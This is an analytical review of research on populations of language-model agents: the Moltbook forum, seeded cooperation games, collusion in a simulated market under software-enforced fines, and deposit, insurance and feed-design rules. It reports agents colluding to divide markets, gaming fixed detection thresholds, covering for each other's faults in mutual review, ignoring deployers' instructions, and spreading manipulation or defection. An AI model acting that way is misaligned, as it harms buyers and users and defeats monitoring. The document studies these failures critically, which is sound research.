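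Votes are a poor sign of approval. Zhang and colleagues report a post with 730,718 upvotes, although their data contain only 27,269 agents. Another post included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts that Li had linked to the flood of comments on 5 February. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Moltbook rewards attacks, because posts that tried to manipulate other agents averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. But the four highest-scoring posts account for at least 174 of those 309 points.

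### Conversations that stop after one reply

Agents on Moltbook rarely have conversations in which they could persuade one another. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Feng and colleagues put the figure at 2.9% and Li at 1.1%; the estimates differ partly because they come from different data. Li gives 20–30% as typical of human social networks. Zhang and colleagues also found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post and that no thread went deeper than four levels. Threads on Reddit often go deeper than ten levels.

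An agent might still be influenced by what it reads even if it doesn't reply twice. Li and colleagues tested one form of this influence by comparing the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post, and the 20 it wrote afterwards, with the post itself. Any increase in similarity from the earlier posts to the later ones was no larger than for random posts from the same day, so commenting on a post apparently didn't lead an agent to take up its subject.

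Li uses word counts to measure how quickly human influence fades along a chain of replies, and reports a "half-life" of 0.58 replies in threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 in those started by autonomous ones. Opening posts by human-influenced accounts averaged 119 words, replies 65, and replies to replies 16. Comments are shorter than posts on most forums, so this drop in length doesn't show that human influence fades.

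A post can still influence the replies it gets, because a language model's answer depends on the text it is given. A hostile post can provoke a hostile comment even if the agent behaves as usual an hour later. Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts and 3.6% of those under other posts, though the subject of the post may explain some of that difference. Among the replies to manipulative posts that Zhang and colleagues studied, 7.5% warned against the post, 4.9% went along with it, and 17.0% discussed it as an interesting idea.

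An agent can compromise safety in a single reply, for example by giving away a secret key, even if its posts the next day are unchanged. Lasting influence matters more if good behaviour is to spread, since a norm has to persist until the agent's next visit.

### Slow changes over months

Most of these results come from Moltbook's first weeks, but Lai and colleagues followed it until mid-June. They measured how varied each agent's writing was within a week, using a scale on which two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same Reddit user in one week were 0.79 apart on average, and posts by the same Moltbook agent were 0.49 apart. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its posts fell by 0.013 per week. The researchers found this decline both when they followed the same agents over time and when they compared older with newer agents in the same week, so agents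 do seem to become more repetitive with age.

Evidence that agents also become more like one another is much weaker. An agent's distance from the most similar posts by others fell by 0.0024 per week, but this effect was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week.

Even a clear narrowing could have causes other than the influence of other agents. An agent that rereads its own notes may repeat itself, and a change to its base model or its owner's instructions could have the same effect. Still, 34 of the 50 owners who answered the question said that other agents' reactions affected their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. Owners can see their agent's memory files, so they may have noticed something that doesn't show up in averages over thousands of posts, or they may have mistaken coincidence for influence.

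Posts in a community can become more alike without any agent changing. If five agents write about poetry and five about software, the community becomes much more uniform when the software agents leave. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) reviews earlier work that traced growing similarity within some Moltbook communities to which agents joined and stayed. Kopteva's own measurements from April and May show that the subject matter of the whole feed loses much of its resemblance to earlier material within several hours. A researcher who wants to know whether agents influence each other therefore has to follow the same agents over time and account for shared news.

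### Complaints and warnings

Some agents object to what others do. During the mbc-20 craze, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (blocks of code). Agents complained even in communities that the token posts had not reached. Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement.

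Enforcement would require some consequence for the offender, and none is reported. The data contain about 597,000 token posts, or nearly 2,000 for every complaint. Token posts became much rarer after 9 February, but nothing links the decline to the complaints, and a token craze can also end because the tokens run out or lose their appeal. Some owners may have been annoyed themselves and told their agents to complain.

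Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied replies to risky instructions. They labelled 18.4% of 39,026 posts "action-inducing" because they contained at least one term from a list that included "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to". They then sorted 5,712 comments by keywords, counting those with language such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. Such comments were more common under action-inducing posts than under others. Manik and Wang interpret this as a rudimentary form of self-regulation.

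The word lists make this hard to interpret. Advice to read more poetry would count as action-inducing if it used the word "should". Replies to a post about running a program safely would count as rebukes if they agreed about what is unsafe. Even if every label were correct, the study would show only that agents write warnings. Manik and Wang had no record of whether anyone carried out the instructions, and they did not compare what posters wrote before and after a warning.

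Their study therefore doesn't show that rebukes change behaviour. The results on votes and comments give some reason to doubt that they do, but Li and colleagues never looked at agents that had received a rebuke. A variant of the randomised trial of warnings about secret keys could test this directly. The researcher would warn a random half of the authors who tell others to run a command, then compare how often authors in each half do it again over the next week. If the warned authors did it less, the researcher would still have to find out whether the agents had responded to the warning themselves or their owners had read it and changed the agents' instructions.

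## Techniques that change the agents

Nobody has shown that a warning on Moltbook changes what the warned agent does next. In a closed game, researchers can test this kind of influence directly, because they choose which agents try to persuade the others and can count the votes. They can also train an agent or rewrite its instructions, then see whether the whole group does better.

A developer who tests the training on one agent alone may miss problems that appear when agents work in teams. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following the ethical rules in their specifications. Agents that worked on a small part of a task overlooked limits that applied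 to the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. A population test can catch such failures and can also show whether good behaviour spreads to agents that did not receive the training.

### The Red-Black Game

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) claim in *You Only Align Once* that cooperation spreads from a trained agent to untrained ones. They trained a seed agent to cooperate and to try to win over the untrained agents around it. They tested it in the Red-Black Game, an exercise from a 1969 handbook for human relations training. Two teams of five play ten rounds, and in each round a team chooses Black (cooperate) or Red (defect).

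| | Other team chooses Black | Other team chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Own team chooses Black** | +3 for each team | −6 for own team, +6 for the other |
| **Own team chooses Red** | +6 for own team, −6 for the other | −3 for each team |

A team scores three points more by choosing Red, whatever the other team does, yet both teams score more if both choose Black than if both choose Red. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times as much, which makes betrayal more tempting. Two teams that always choose Black earn a combined 150 points.

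Before each choice, the teammates take turns recommending a colour and giving reasons, then decide by majority vote. The software deletes the discussion after each round but keeps the results. Versions of the game use different stories with similar payoffs, such as two nations deciding whether to pay into a joint climate fund.

To train the seed, Hsing and colleagues compared seven models and picked the most cooperative, Kimi-K2, as the teacher and the least cooperative, Qwen3-14B, as the pupil. Kimi-K2 wrote example answers for 10,000 games in five stories. The researchers told it to analyse the state of the game, respond to teammates, argue from the welfare of both teams, keep cooperating even after the other side had exploited it, and always end with a vote to cooperate. They discarded answers that argued for retaliation and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the rest, so the seed learned to argue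 for Black as well as vote for it.

### One seed among four untrained teammates

The main tests used three versions that the seed had not seen in training: a trade war, a dispute over computer chips, and a bare version with only points. Teams of five unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. The rate was 62.2% with one seed and 95.6% with five.

Part of the first increase comes from the seed's own vote, not from persuasion. If five untrained agents voted independently, a team rate of 24.8% would mean that each voted Black about 36% of the time. If an agent that always votes Black replaced one of them, the team would need only two Black votes from the other four, which would happen about 45% of the time. Real votes aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that persuasion accounts for only the rise from about 45% to 62%. Three seeds are a majority, so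 they can decide the vote without persuading anyone.

Hsing and colleagues checked this by muting the seeds, which could still recommend and vote Black but could not give reasons. With one muted seed, the cooperation rate was only 38%, and they conclude that the seeds' arguments caused the effect.

However, they report 50% cooperation with three or four muted seeds, although three Black votes out of five should make the team choose Black every time. Muting may have changed how the seeds voted, or the rate may cover both teams, with one always choosing Black and the other always choosing Red. The second explanation would also account for the two teams' combined score of exactly zero. If the 38% covers both teams as well, it can't be compared with the 62.2%, and the muted seed's own team may have cooperated in as many as 76% of rounds. The researchers have released their code, so others could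 settle the question.

Better evidence of persuasion comes from a different game, in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Hsing and colleagues counted only the untrained agents' contributions, not the seeds'. The average contribution rose from 58.5 without a seed to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The seeds did influence their neighbours, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

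The researchers also fine-tuned a control agent on general reasoning problems. Teams of five control agents cooperated in 31% of rounds, so the cooperative content of the training matters. A single control agent among four untrained ones still raised the rate to 41%, which again suggests that not all of the increase to 62.2% came from cooperative arguments. Prompting could also produce a good persuader. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the seed when its prompt told it to value everyone's welfare equally, but worse without that prompt.

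The effect also varied with the story. In a smaller set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the dispute over chips, but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war. In teams of 10 and 15, cooperation reached 98–100% in both stories when a fifth of the agents were seeds. Hsing and colleagues infer that seeding gets easier as groups grow, though 15 agents are a small basis for that claim. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which used no such seeds, selfish strategies came to dominate groups of 64 in all three games tested, while groups of four kept more of their cooperative strategies. Seeds may therefore face more resistance in large groups than they did in these tests.

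### After the seeds leave

A seed would be most useful if its influence lasted after it was removed. Hsing and colleagues waited until teams were cooperating steadily, then replaced the seeds with untrained agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams with three.

They compare these results with the 24.8% for teams that never met a seed, but that comparison overstates the seeds' effect. The teams in this test had already reached high cooperation, so they were probably more receptive than average. These teams also played some of the training stories. Cooperation persisted almost fully in the pandemic story, where unmodified Qwen3-14B had scored 138 out of 150 in the initial comparison of models and may not have needed a seed. But cooperation persisted just as well in a story about AI safety research, where the same model had scored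 −42, so a high initial score can't be the whole explanation.

Hsing and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been following a record of successful cooperation rather than a norm they had accepted. The researchers say that separating the two would require starting a new game with agents that had once met a seed.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had already run a similar test with simpler seeds in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. In their game, ten agents start with 10 tokens each and decide how much to put into a pool, which the software triples and divides equally. If everyone puts in all 10 tokens, each agent ends up with 30, but an agent that keeps its 10 while the others contribute everything ends up with 37. Hu and colleagues replaced none, one or two of the ten agents with programs that set an example by always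 contributing everything they had, without making any arguments.

Without generous programs playing alongside them, the share that agents contributed fell by about three percentage points a round. One generous program almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. After ten rounds, each agent entered a one-off game with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played alongside the generous programs did not give a significantly greater share in this game than the rest. The base model mattered most. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed generous, while GPT-4.1 gave very little, except after games with two generous programs and public contributions.

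Each combination of conditions had only three games, so a modest lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. A seed that gives reasons might also have a more lasting effect than one that silently sets an example. But the result is unsurprising. The base model doesn't change, so any lasting influence has to be in the text that the agent carries forward. On Moltbook, a seed would have to get its norm into the memory files that other agents read on their next visit.

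### From voting to trading

Hsing and colleagues also tried their trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents move around a grid and gather sugar and spice. Every agent needs both to survive but uses up one much faster, so it has to trade. Two agents that meet can chat and agree on an exchange, and each then decides whether to keep its promise.

One population ran on the trained model and the other on unmodified Qwen3-14B. Prompts told all the agents in both to exploit others. In the trained population, 91.5% of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% in the other, and 85% of agents avoided starvation, compared with 13%. This shows that a disposition learned in one game carried over to another. Since every agent in the trained population had the training, it doesn't show that cooperation spread from one agent to the next.

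A second experiment did test for spread, by mixing trained altruists with untrained agents that had neutral prompts. Trades between the two kinds usually succeeded, but spread requires the untrained agents to trade better with each other. Trades between untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time without altruists, 34.5% when altruists made up a fifth of the population, 30.2% at two-fifths and 38.2% at half. Late in the simulation, the rate was 55.3% when half the population were altruists and 17.9% when none were. But the late figures cover only the survivors, and three-quarters of the agents in the population without altruists starved.

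*Alignment Propagation*, a conference abstract by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues on the same work, attributes this to how agents communicate. Seeds that address their whole team need to make up only a fifth of the group, while seeds that talk to one partner at a time need to make up about half. On Moltbook, a fifth of the accounts that had posted or commented by mid-June would be about 36,000 agents, and half would be about 91,000. Training half of a population is close to aligning each agent separately, which seeding is supposed to avoid.

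### When cooperation is the wrong measure

The trained agents in Sugarscape ignored instructions to exploit others. This is good if the instructions come from a scammer, but it also means that the training made the agents less obedient to whoever deploys them. Agents can cooperate with each other without being aligned with their users. The prisoner's dilemma, on which the Red-Black Game is based, is an example, since its two players are usually described as criminals who cooperate by refusing to tell the police what the other did.

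Suppose two coding agents review each other's work for different users. Each gets a better rating if its own faults go unreported, and a small bonus for reporting the other's. If both keep quiet, both do well and are cooperating perfectly in the terms of the game, but their users get faulty software. A seed that urged the agents to consider their joint welfare and trust each other would make this problem worse.

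Even in the Red-Black Game, it is unclear whose interests cooperation serves. According to an appendix note in *You Only Align Once*, the opponent in the main experiments always chose Red. Against this opponent, a team that always chooses Red loses 75 points, and so does the other side. A team that always chooses Black loses 150, while the other side gains 150. The seed's advice therefore raises the combined score from −150 to zero but lowers its own team's score by 75. The advice is right if the users want to maximise the combined score, but a user who sent the agent to represent one team could reasonably call the agent misaligned for following it. The goal in the bare version's prompt is "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS", with no indication of whose points count.

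Training can aim for cooperation that is harder to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made agents opportunistic. They then used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for the other player's learning. In three two-player games, the resulting agents earned higher joint payoffs and still resisted greedy partners. Such training would protect the seed's own team, but not people outside the game.

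In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) included such outsiders. In his simulation, 50 hops farms and 50 barley farms, all run by language models, trade in pairs to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in growth. Each agent follows a short written constitution, which it revises after every round. New farms replace 40 of the 100 each round, mostly copying the constitutions of farms that invested heavily in growth, so sending beer to humans makes a farm less likely to be copied. Chassang ran ten 100-round simulations for each starting constitution.

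| Starting constitution | Successful trades | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least half to humans | 99% | 2,371 | 14% |
| Also refuse partners who do not commit to sharing | 92% | 3,412 | 22% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 76% | 3,472 | 27% |
| As above, but relax the rules when sharing is rare | 77% | 4,334 | 33% |

The agents that cooperated most readily with each other did worst for humans, because they traded as willingly with farms that kept everything as with farms that shared. Scoring these populations by successful trades, as Hsing and colleagues did in Sugarscape, would have ranked the least aligned one first. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions, so none solved the problem. Refusing to trade with farms that keep everything also requires agents to read one another's constitutions, which few real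 agents can do.

Some researchers train agents not to cooperate. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), groups of eight agents played a game in which they could gain by colluding. In one version, agents without special training colluded 76.8% of the time, and two training methods reduced this to 57.1% and 35.7%, respectively. Collusion could still spread by imitation when it succeeded. A seed trained to promote cooperation everywhere would work against this training, so the seed would have to learn whom a proposed agreement would hurt.

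### Persuasion towards defection

Hsing and colleagues tested whether the same method could spread bad behaviour. They trained a seed to argue for defection and put it among unmodified Llama-3.1-8B agents. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%, whereas a cooperative seed had raised it to about 92% in similar teams. They report no test with both kinds of seed in one team, but an open network would contain both, since scammers can train seeds too.

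Which behaviour spreads may depend less on the seeds than on what the other agents already tend to do. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much agents learned about their peers in six games. More information tended to improve the outcome in the three games where the agents' usual behaviour served the group, and to worsen it in the other three, for instance by spreading free-riding. Letting more agents see a cooperative seed could therefore backfire if the same channel also shows them how many others are cheating.

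Bad norms can also outlast the agents that introduced them. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a large enough minority could push a population towards a harmful position, and the other agents kept that position after the minority withdrew. Each of those agents still gave acceptable answers when tested alone.

### Training and prompts that made things worse

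Some techniques meant to help a group of agents have harmed it. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents on a series of games, starting with ones that reward defection. The agents seem to have learned to expect betrayal, and their payoffs were more than 27% lower than those of untrained agents. A much simpler change helped in a different game, where four agents succeeded only if they all chose the same risky option. Letting each agent send the others one word beforehand raised coordination from 0% to 96.7%. Untrained agents may therefore already be willing to cooperate and lack only a way to signal it.

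Adding agents that set a good example does not always help either. When *SODE* (2026) made 40% of a group consistent cooperators, the other agents cooperated more if they ran on reasoning models but less if they ran on ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

Changing an agent's prompt costs less than training it, and an owner can do it at any time. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had agents with neutral, benevolent and malicious instructions play games of trust against each other. The neutral agent answered a questionnaire about its character before and after the games. When it ran on Llama 3.3 70B, its agreeableness fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop grew to 0.46 when the researchers repeated its original instructions before every turn. Those instructions called it "a competitive game player", so repeating them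 may have encouraged rivalry. When the researchers also reminded it of kind statements that matched its answers before the games, the drop shrank to 0.06. These questionnaire answers don't show whether the group earned more or cheated less.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) did look at the group, in 1,584 simulations across 16 languages. Giving more agents a prompt intended to make them safer reduced what the study calls "collective pathology" in eight languages and increased it in the other eight. This even split could mean that the prompt has no consistent effect and the differences are due to chance, or, as the study argues, that the effect depends on the language, with a reduction in English and an increase in Japanese. Either way, a developer who tested the prompt only in English would have expected a benefit that Japanese-speaking groups did not get.

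## Techniques that change the rules

A server-enforced limit works the same way in Japanese as in English because it doesn't depend on how an agent interprets a prompt. Moltbook's software could reject an account's second post within 30 minutes, regardless of the agent's base model or motive. Other rules leave an action possible but make it more expensive, for example by taking a deposit from any agent that sends spam. An institution, in this sense, is a set of rules that the environment or the other agents enforce.

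### Fees and deposits

Checking posts costs far more than producing spam, so Zoellner suggests in *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* that a site charge a fee for each identity and set it above the cost of detecting a spammer. If detection costs the site $3 per spammer and an account costs $4, the fee from each banned account covers the cost of detecting it.

The fee also has to exceed what an account can earn before the site bans it. Zoellner notes that many bots already make a profit at $8 a month. If a spamming account earns $12 before its ban, the fee must be above $12 to make spam unprofitable, and honest agents have to pay it too. At $13 each, an owner with 88 agents would pay $1,144.

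A deposit is cheaper for honest agents because they get it back. Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule, and the site catches it with probability *p* and keeps its deposit *D*. On average the agent makes *g* − *pD*, so breaking the rule doesn't pay if

pD > g

If the agent gains $12 and has an 80% chance of being caught, the deposit has to be more than $12 / 0.8 = $15. With a $14 deposit, the agent still comes out 80 cents ahead on average, and with a $16 deposit it loses 80 cents on average.

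The required deposit rises quickly as detection gets worse. If the site catches only one offence in a hundred, the deposit has to exceed $1,200, which few hobbyists would leave with a website. Honest agents also lose money if the site wrongly accuses them. If that happens to 2% of them, a $15 deposit costs each honest agent 30 cents on average, and a $1,200 deposit costs $24. It may be better for the site to take back the $12 gain whenever it catches an offender, since a deposit of just over $3 could then replace the $15 one.

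The formula assumes that the site checks each offence separately. An agent that commits 50 offences before the first check gains $600 and loses one deposit. The formula also assumes that whoever controls the behaviour cares about the money. On Moltbook, the owner would pay, and the agent might not know about the deposit. If a stranger's message tricks an agent into sending spam, the deposit can't deter the agent, but it gives the owner a reason to secure the agent better.

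### When nobody can pay for the harm

For higher stakes, Zoellner proposes compulsory insurance. The AIs in his terraforming example work under a contract that requires them to make a planet habitable and forbids things like covering it in radioactive dust for 99 years. Each AI must buy insurance that pays damages if the AI breaks the contract. The insurer would then have a financial reason to check each AI beforehand and charge more for risky ones.

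Insurance can help when an owner has too little money to care about the full harm of an accident. Suppose an owner with $100,000 could spend $1,000 on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 million accident by one in 1,000. The safeguard prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the owner can't lose more than $100,000, so the safeguard saves them only $100 on average. An insurer able to pay the full $10 million would save $10,000 in expected claims and could refuse to cover anyone without the safeguard.

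This raises the limit but doesn't remove it. No insurer could pay for a ruined planet, and the threat of damages can't deter anyone if the disaster would leave nobody to claim them.

The insurer also has to estimate the risk correctly. If an agent has a 5% chance of a breach that would cost $1 million, a fair premium is $50,000. If the agent can make the risk look like 0.1%, it pays only $1,000. The agents that are best at hiding their risk would get the best deals, which is why Zoellner requires the insurer to be more intelligent than the agent. He also assumes that the insurer won't look for loopholes, for example by refusing to pay because the contract didn't mention a particular kind of harm.

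### Fines in a simulated market

Zoellner's schemes are untested, but *Institutional AI* reports an experiment with fines in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises.

Suppose two firms can each make two products. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while firm 2's costs are the other way round. The price of each product is $100 minus $1 for every unit sold. If the firms compete, each makes about 23 units of the product it can make for $40 and 13 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round. This is a Cournot–Nash equilibrium, because neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

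The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes only 30 units of its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $900. Buyers pay more for fewer goods. Either firm could make an extra $100 in one round by selling 10 units of its rival's product, so the arrangement lasts only if neither does this. Earlier research found that language models divide markets this way without instructions to collude and without talking to each other.

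The experiment compared three versions of the market. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt included a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and a warning that someone might monitor its decisions. In the third, software enforced the rules using a "governance graph", a public file that lists every status a firm can have and what moves it from one status to another.

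In the third version, each firm starts in good standing. A detector with fixed thresholds looks for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. If it finds them, the firm gets a warning, then fines that rise from 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Firms can return to good standing by changing their behaviour. Each round, every firm reads a notice of its own status and its rival's.

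The researchers' condition for deterrence has the same form as the one for deposits:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is a firm's gain from collusion per round, *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss from that sanction. In the example above, the gain is $178. The lowest fine would be 35% of $900, or $315, so collusion would become unprofitable if the firm expected a fine in more than about 56% of rounds.

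GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash controlled the firms, and each run paired either two copies of one model or two different models. Each version had 90 runs, and each run received a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
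| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six model pairings. Runs with the same models are not independent, so the researchers also counted each pairing as one observation. If enforcement had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

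The threat of fines was rarely enough by itself to prevent collusion. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and firms in 81 of the 90 runs received at least one warning or penalty. The institution mostly worked by correcting firms after they had started to collude.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices told firms under review to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying directly lowers the collusion score. A version with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

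A more serious problem is that the detector and the score largely measure the same things: how concentrated each product's sales are and how much each firm specialises. Firms could therefore keep prices high and still get a perfect score. Suppose, in the example above, that each firm makes 15 units of both products. The price is still $70, and each firm earns $750, more than it would earn by competing. But the run would get a perfect score of 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The detector might catch this because it also looks for firms whose outputs stay too similar, but the score doesn't include that check. The fall in profit doesn't show whether buyers benefited, because some of it comes from the fines. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

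### Punishment by other agents

In that market, software chose whom to fine, and the firms paid nothing towards enforcement. An institution can instead leave punishment to the agents, as Emergence World did by letting them vote to remove a resident. In experiments with people, cooperation can improve when players can pay to punish those who contribute too little.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested a rule change with models that are now old. Twelve agents played a Donor Game, in which one agent of each pair gives up some of its resources and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how generous their partner had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations. In a second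 version, a donor could also spend *x* units to take 2*x* from the recipient.

The option to punish helped groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents somewhat, made little difference to GPT-4o and left Gemini 1.5 Flash much poorer. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and each unit they spent on punishment destroyed two more. GPT-4o punished in 1.65% of encounters and Claude in 0.06%.

Claude punished so rarely that its improvement is hard to explain. At a rate of 0.06%, it punished only about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but chance is also a plausible explanation, because Claude's results varied greatly between runs even in the version without punishment, where two of the five groups never developed much cooperation.

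Later work is less encouraging. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed to a shared pool, saw what the others had given, and could then pay to punish them. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and agents that contributed more were punished more. People sometimes punish generous players too, often as revenge for an earlier punishment, but revenge doesn't explain the agents' choices. The punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted how much it gave out in the next, and the models with the strongest tendency to punish contributors already did so in round 1. The name given to the sanction did not explain the pattern either.

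Even agents that chose the right targets would face a second free-rider problem. An agent that punishes gives up some of its own payoff, while the whole group benefits, so each agent does better if another does the punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round whether to join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. According to the paper's full title, reasoning models "become free-riders" in such games.

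These results suggest that software-enforced rules work better than punishment by other agents, but the experiments used different games and models. A direct comparison would test both in the same game, with the same agents and equal penalties.

### Six changes to a social network

Rules can also change what agents see, without punishing anyone. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six such changes on a simulated network of 500 users, each a language model playing an American with a profile based on survey data. Over 10,000 steps, users picked at random could post about the news, repost or follow someone. Half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed and half from popular posts by others.

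With no changes, about 92% of follows were between users on the same political side, and the top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers. The researchers then tested each change in five runs.

| Change | Followers of the most followed user | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show other accounts' posts in order of time | 56 | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gained influence |
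| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from the other political side | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Partisan users lost influence, but attention became slightly more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' biographies | 192 | Little change |

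Favouring empathy and reasoning also raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13%, the largest improvement on that measure. No change fixed all three problems, and the two most effective changes each made something else worse. An experimenter who measured only equality would have recommended the chronological feed and missed the extra influence it gave partisan users.

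Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come more from the basic design of social media than from the algorithms that choose posts. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the unchanged network already filled half of each feed based on popularity. Removing the popularity-based selection greatly reduced inequality, so how posts were chosen clearly caused part of it.

The results are also a poor guide to what the same changes would do on Moltbook. The simulation picked users at random, so none could post much more often than the rest. On Moltbook, a chronological feed would give most of the space to whichever agents post most, and ten accounts already write about half the posts. An experimenter would have to combine this feed with an enforced posting limit.

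The simulated users represented people, so the researchers' own warnings about checking such simulations apply. A later study, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes Meta researchers, did part of this check. It tested three ways of showing more verified news to 13,835 simulated users. Moving news towards the top of the feed had the largest effect. For another method, adding more news posts, the team compared the simulation with an experiment on people and found effects in the same direction. For a forum of AI agents, the equivalent check would compare the simulation with a trial on a live agent network.

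### A partly sealed economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) design rules for a whole market of agents. Their term "sandbox economy" means a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect such an economy to emerge by accident with few barriers, and would prefer that people build one deliberately with controlled openings. One danger they see is a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden stock market collapse.

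A separate currency for agents could provide part of the barrier. Suppose two people's assistants want to book the same holiday flat. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which the first can later spend on something that matters more to its user. The separate currency would give users' bank accounts some protection if prices inside the sandbox collapsed. Every user could start with the same amount, although more capable agents might still bargain better. People would supervise the exchange of agent currency for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues do not want to seal the economy completely, because agents that could never affect the outside world would be useless.

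Other parts of the design make cheating easier to detect or less worthwhile. Each agent would have a lasting identity and signed records of its past dealings, which regulators could revoke. A good record takes time to build, so an agent that has one would have something to lose by cheating. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human would stop one owner from collecting thousands of starting allowances. The law could also hold a coordinated group of agents responsible as one entity, as it does a company, for harm that no single agent caused.

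Oversight would have three levels. AI overseers would watch transactions in real time, a second automated system could freeze suspicious accounts or payments, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Freezing an account can help where a fine would not, because it may stop the damage before it exceeds what anyone could pay.

A separate currency blocks only financial losses, so an agent could still pass a stolen password or harmful instructions to the outside in ordinary text. The barrier also depends on cooperation, since no single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy is. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their design. They recommend supervised pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

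### Obedience and alignment

The enforced rules in the Cournot market gave the firms a reason to compete but may not have changed their goals. *Institutional AI* states that its condition for deterrence works even for purely selfish agents that would collude if nobody enforced the rules. An agent that obeys because software monitors and fines it may be no better aligned than before.

The researchers propose making safety depend on what a group of agents does, whatever the agents' motives. Models can behave well in tests while keeping other goals, so an institution that relies only on observable actions doesn't have to guess those goals. Society treats companies in much the same way. For example, a competition authority checks whether an airline fixes prices, regardless of whether the airline believes in competition.

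This is a good solution when the conflict is between users. The prompt told each firm to maximise its long-run profit, so a firm that colluded was arguably serving its user well at the buyers' expense. A fine brings the user's interest closer to the buyers', and a faithful agent will then compete because that is more profitable.

The answer is less reassuring when an agent works against its own user, because the agent is safe only while the rules are enforced. If the detector fails or the agent finds an unmonitored channel, *p* falls to zero and the agent still has its original motive. Two groups of agents could both collude in 6% of runs while software fines them. If the software stopped, collusion might return to 50% in one group and stay at 6% in the other. Testers could not detect this difference from the groups' scores under enforcement.

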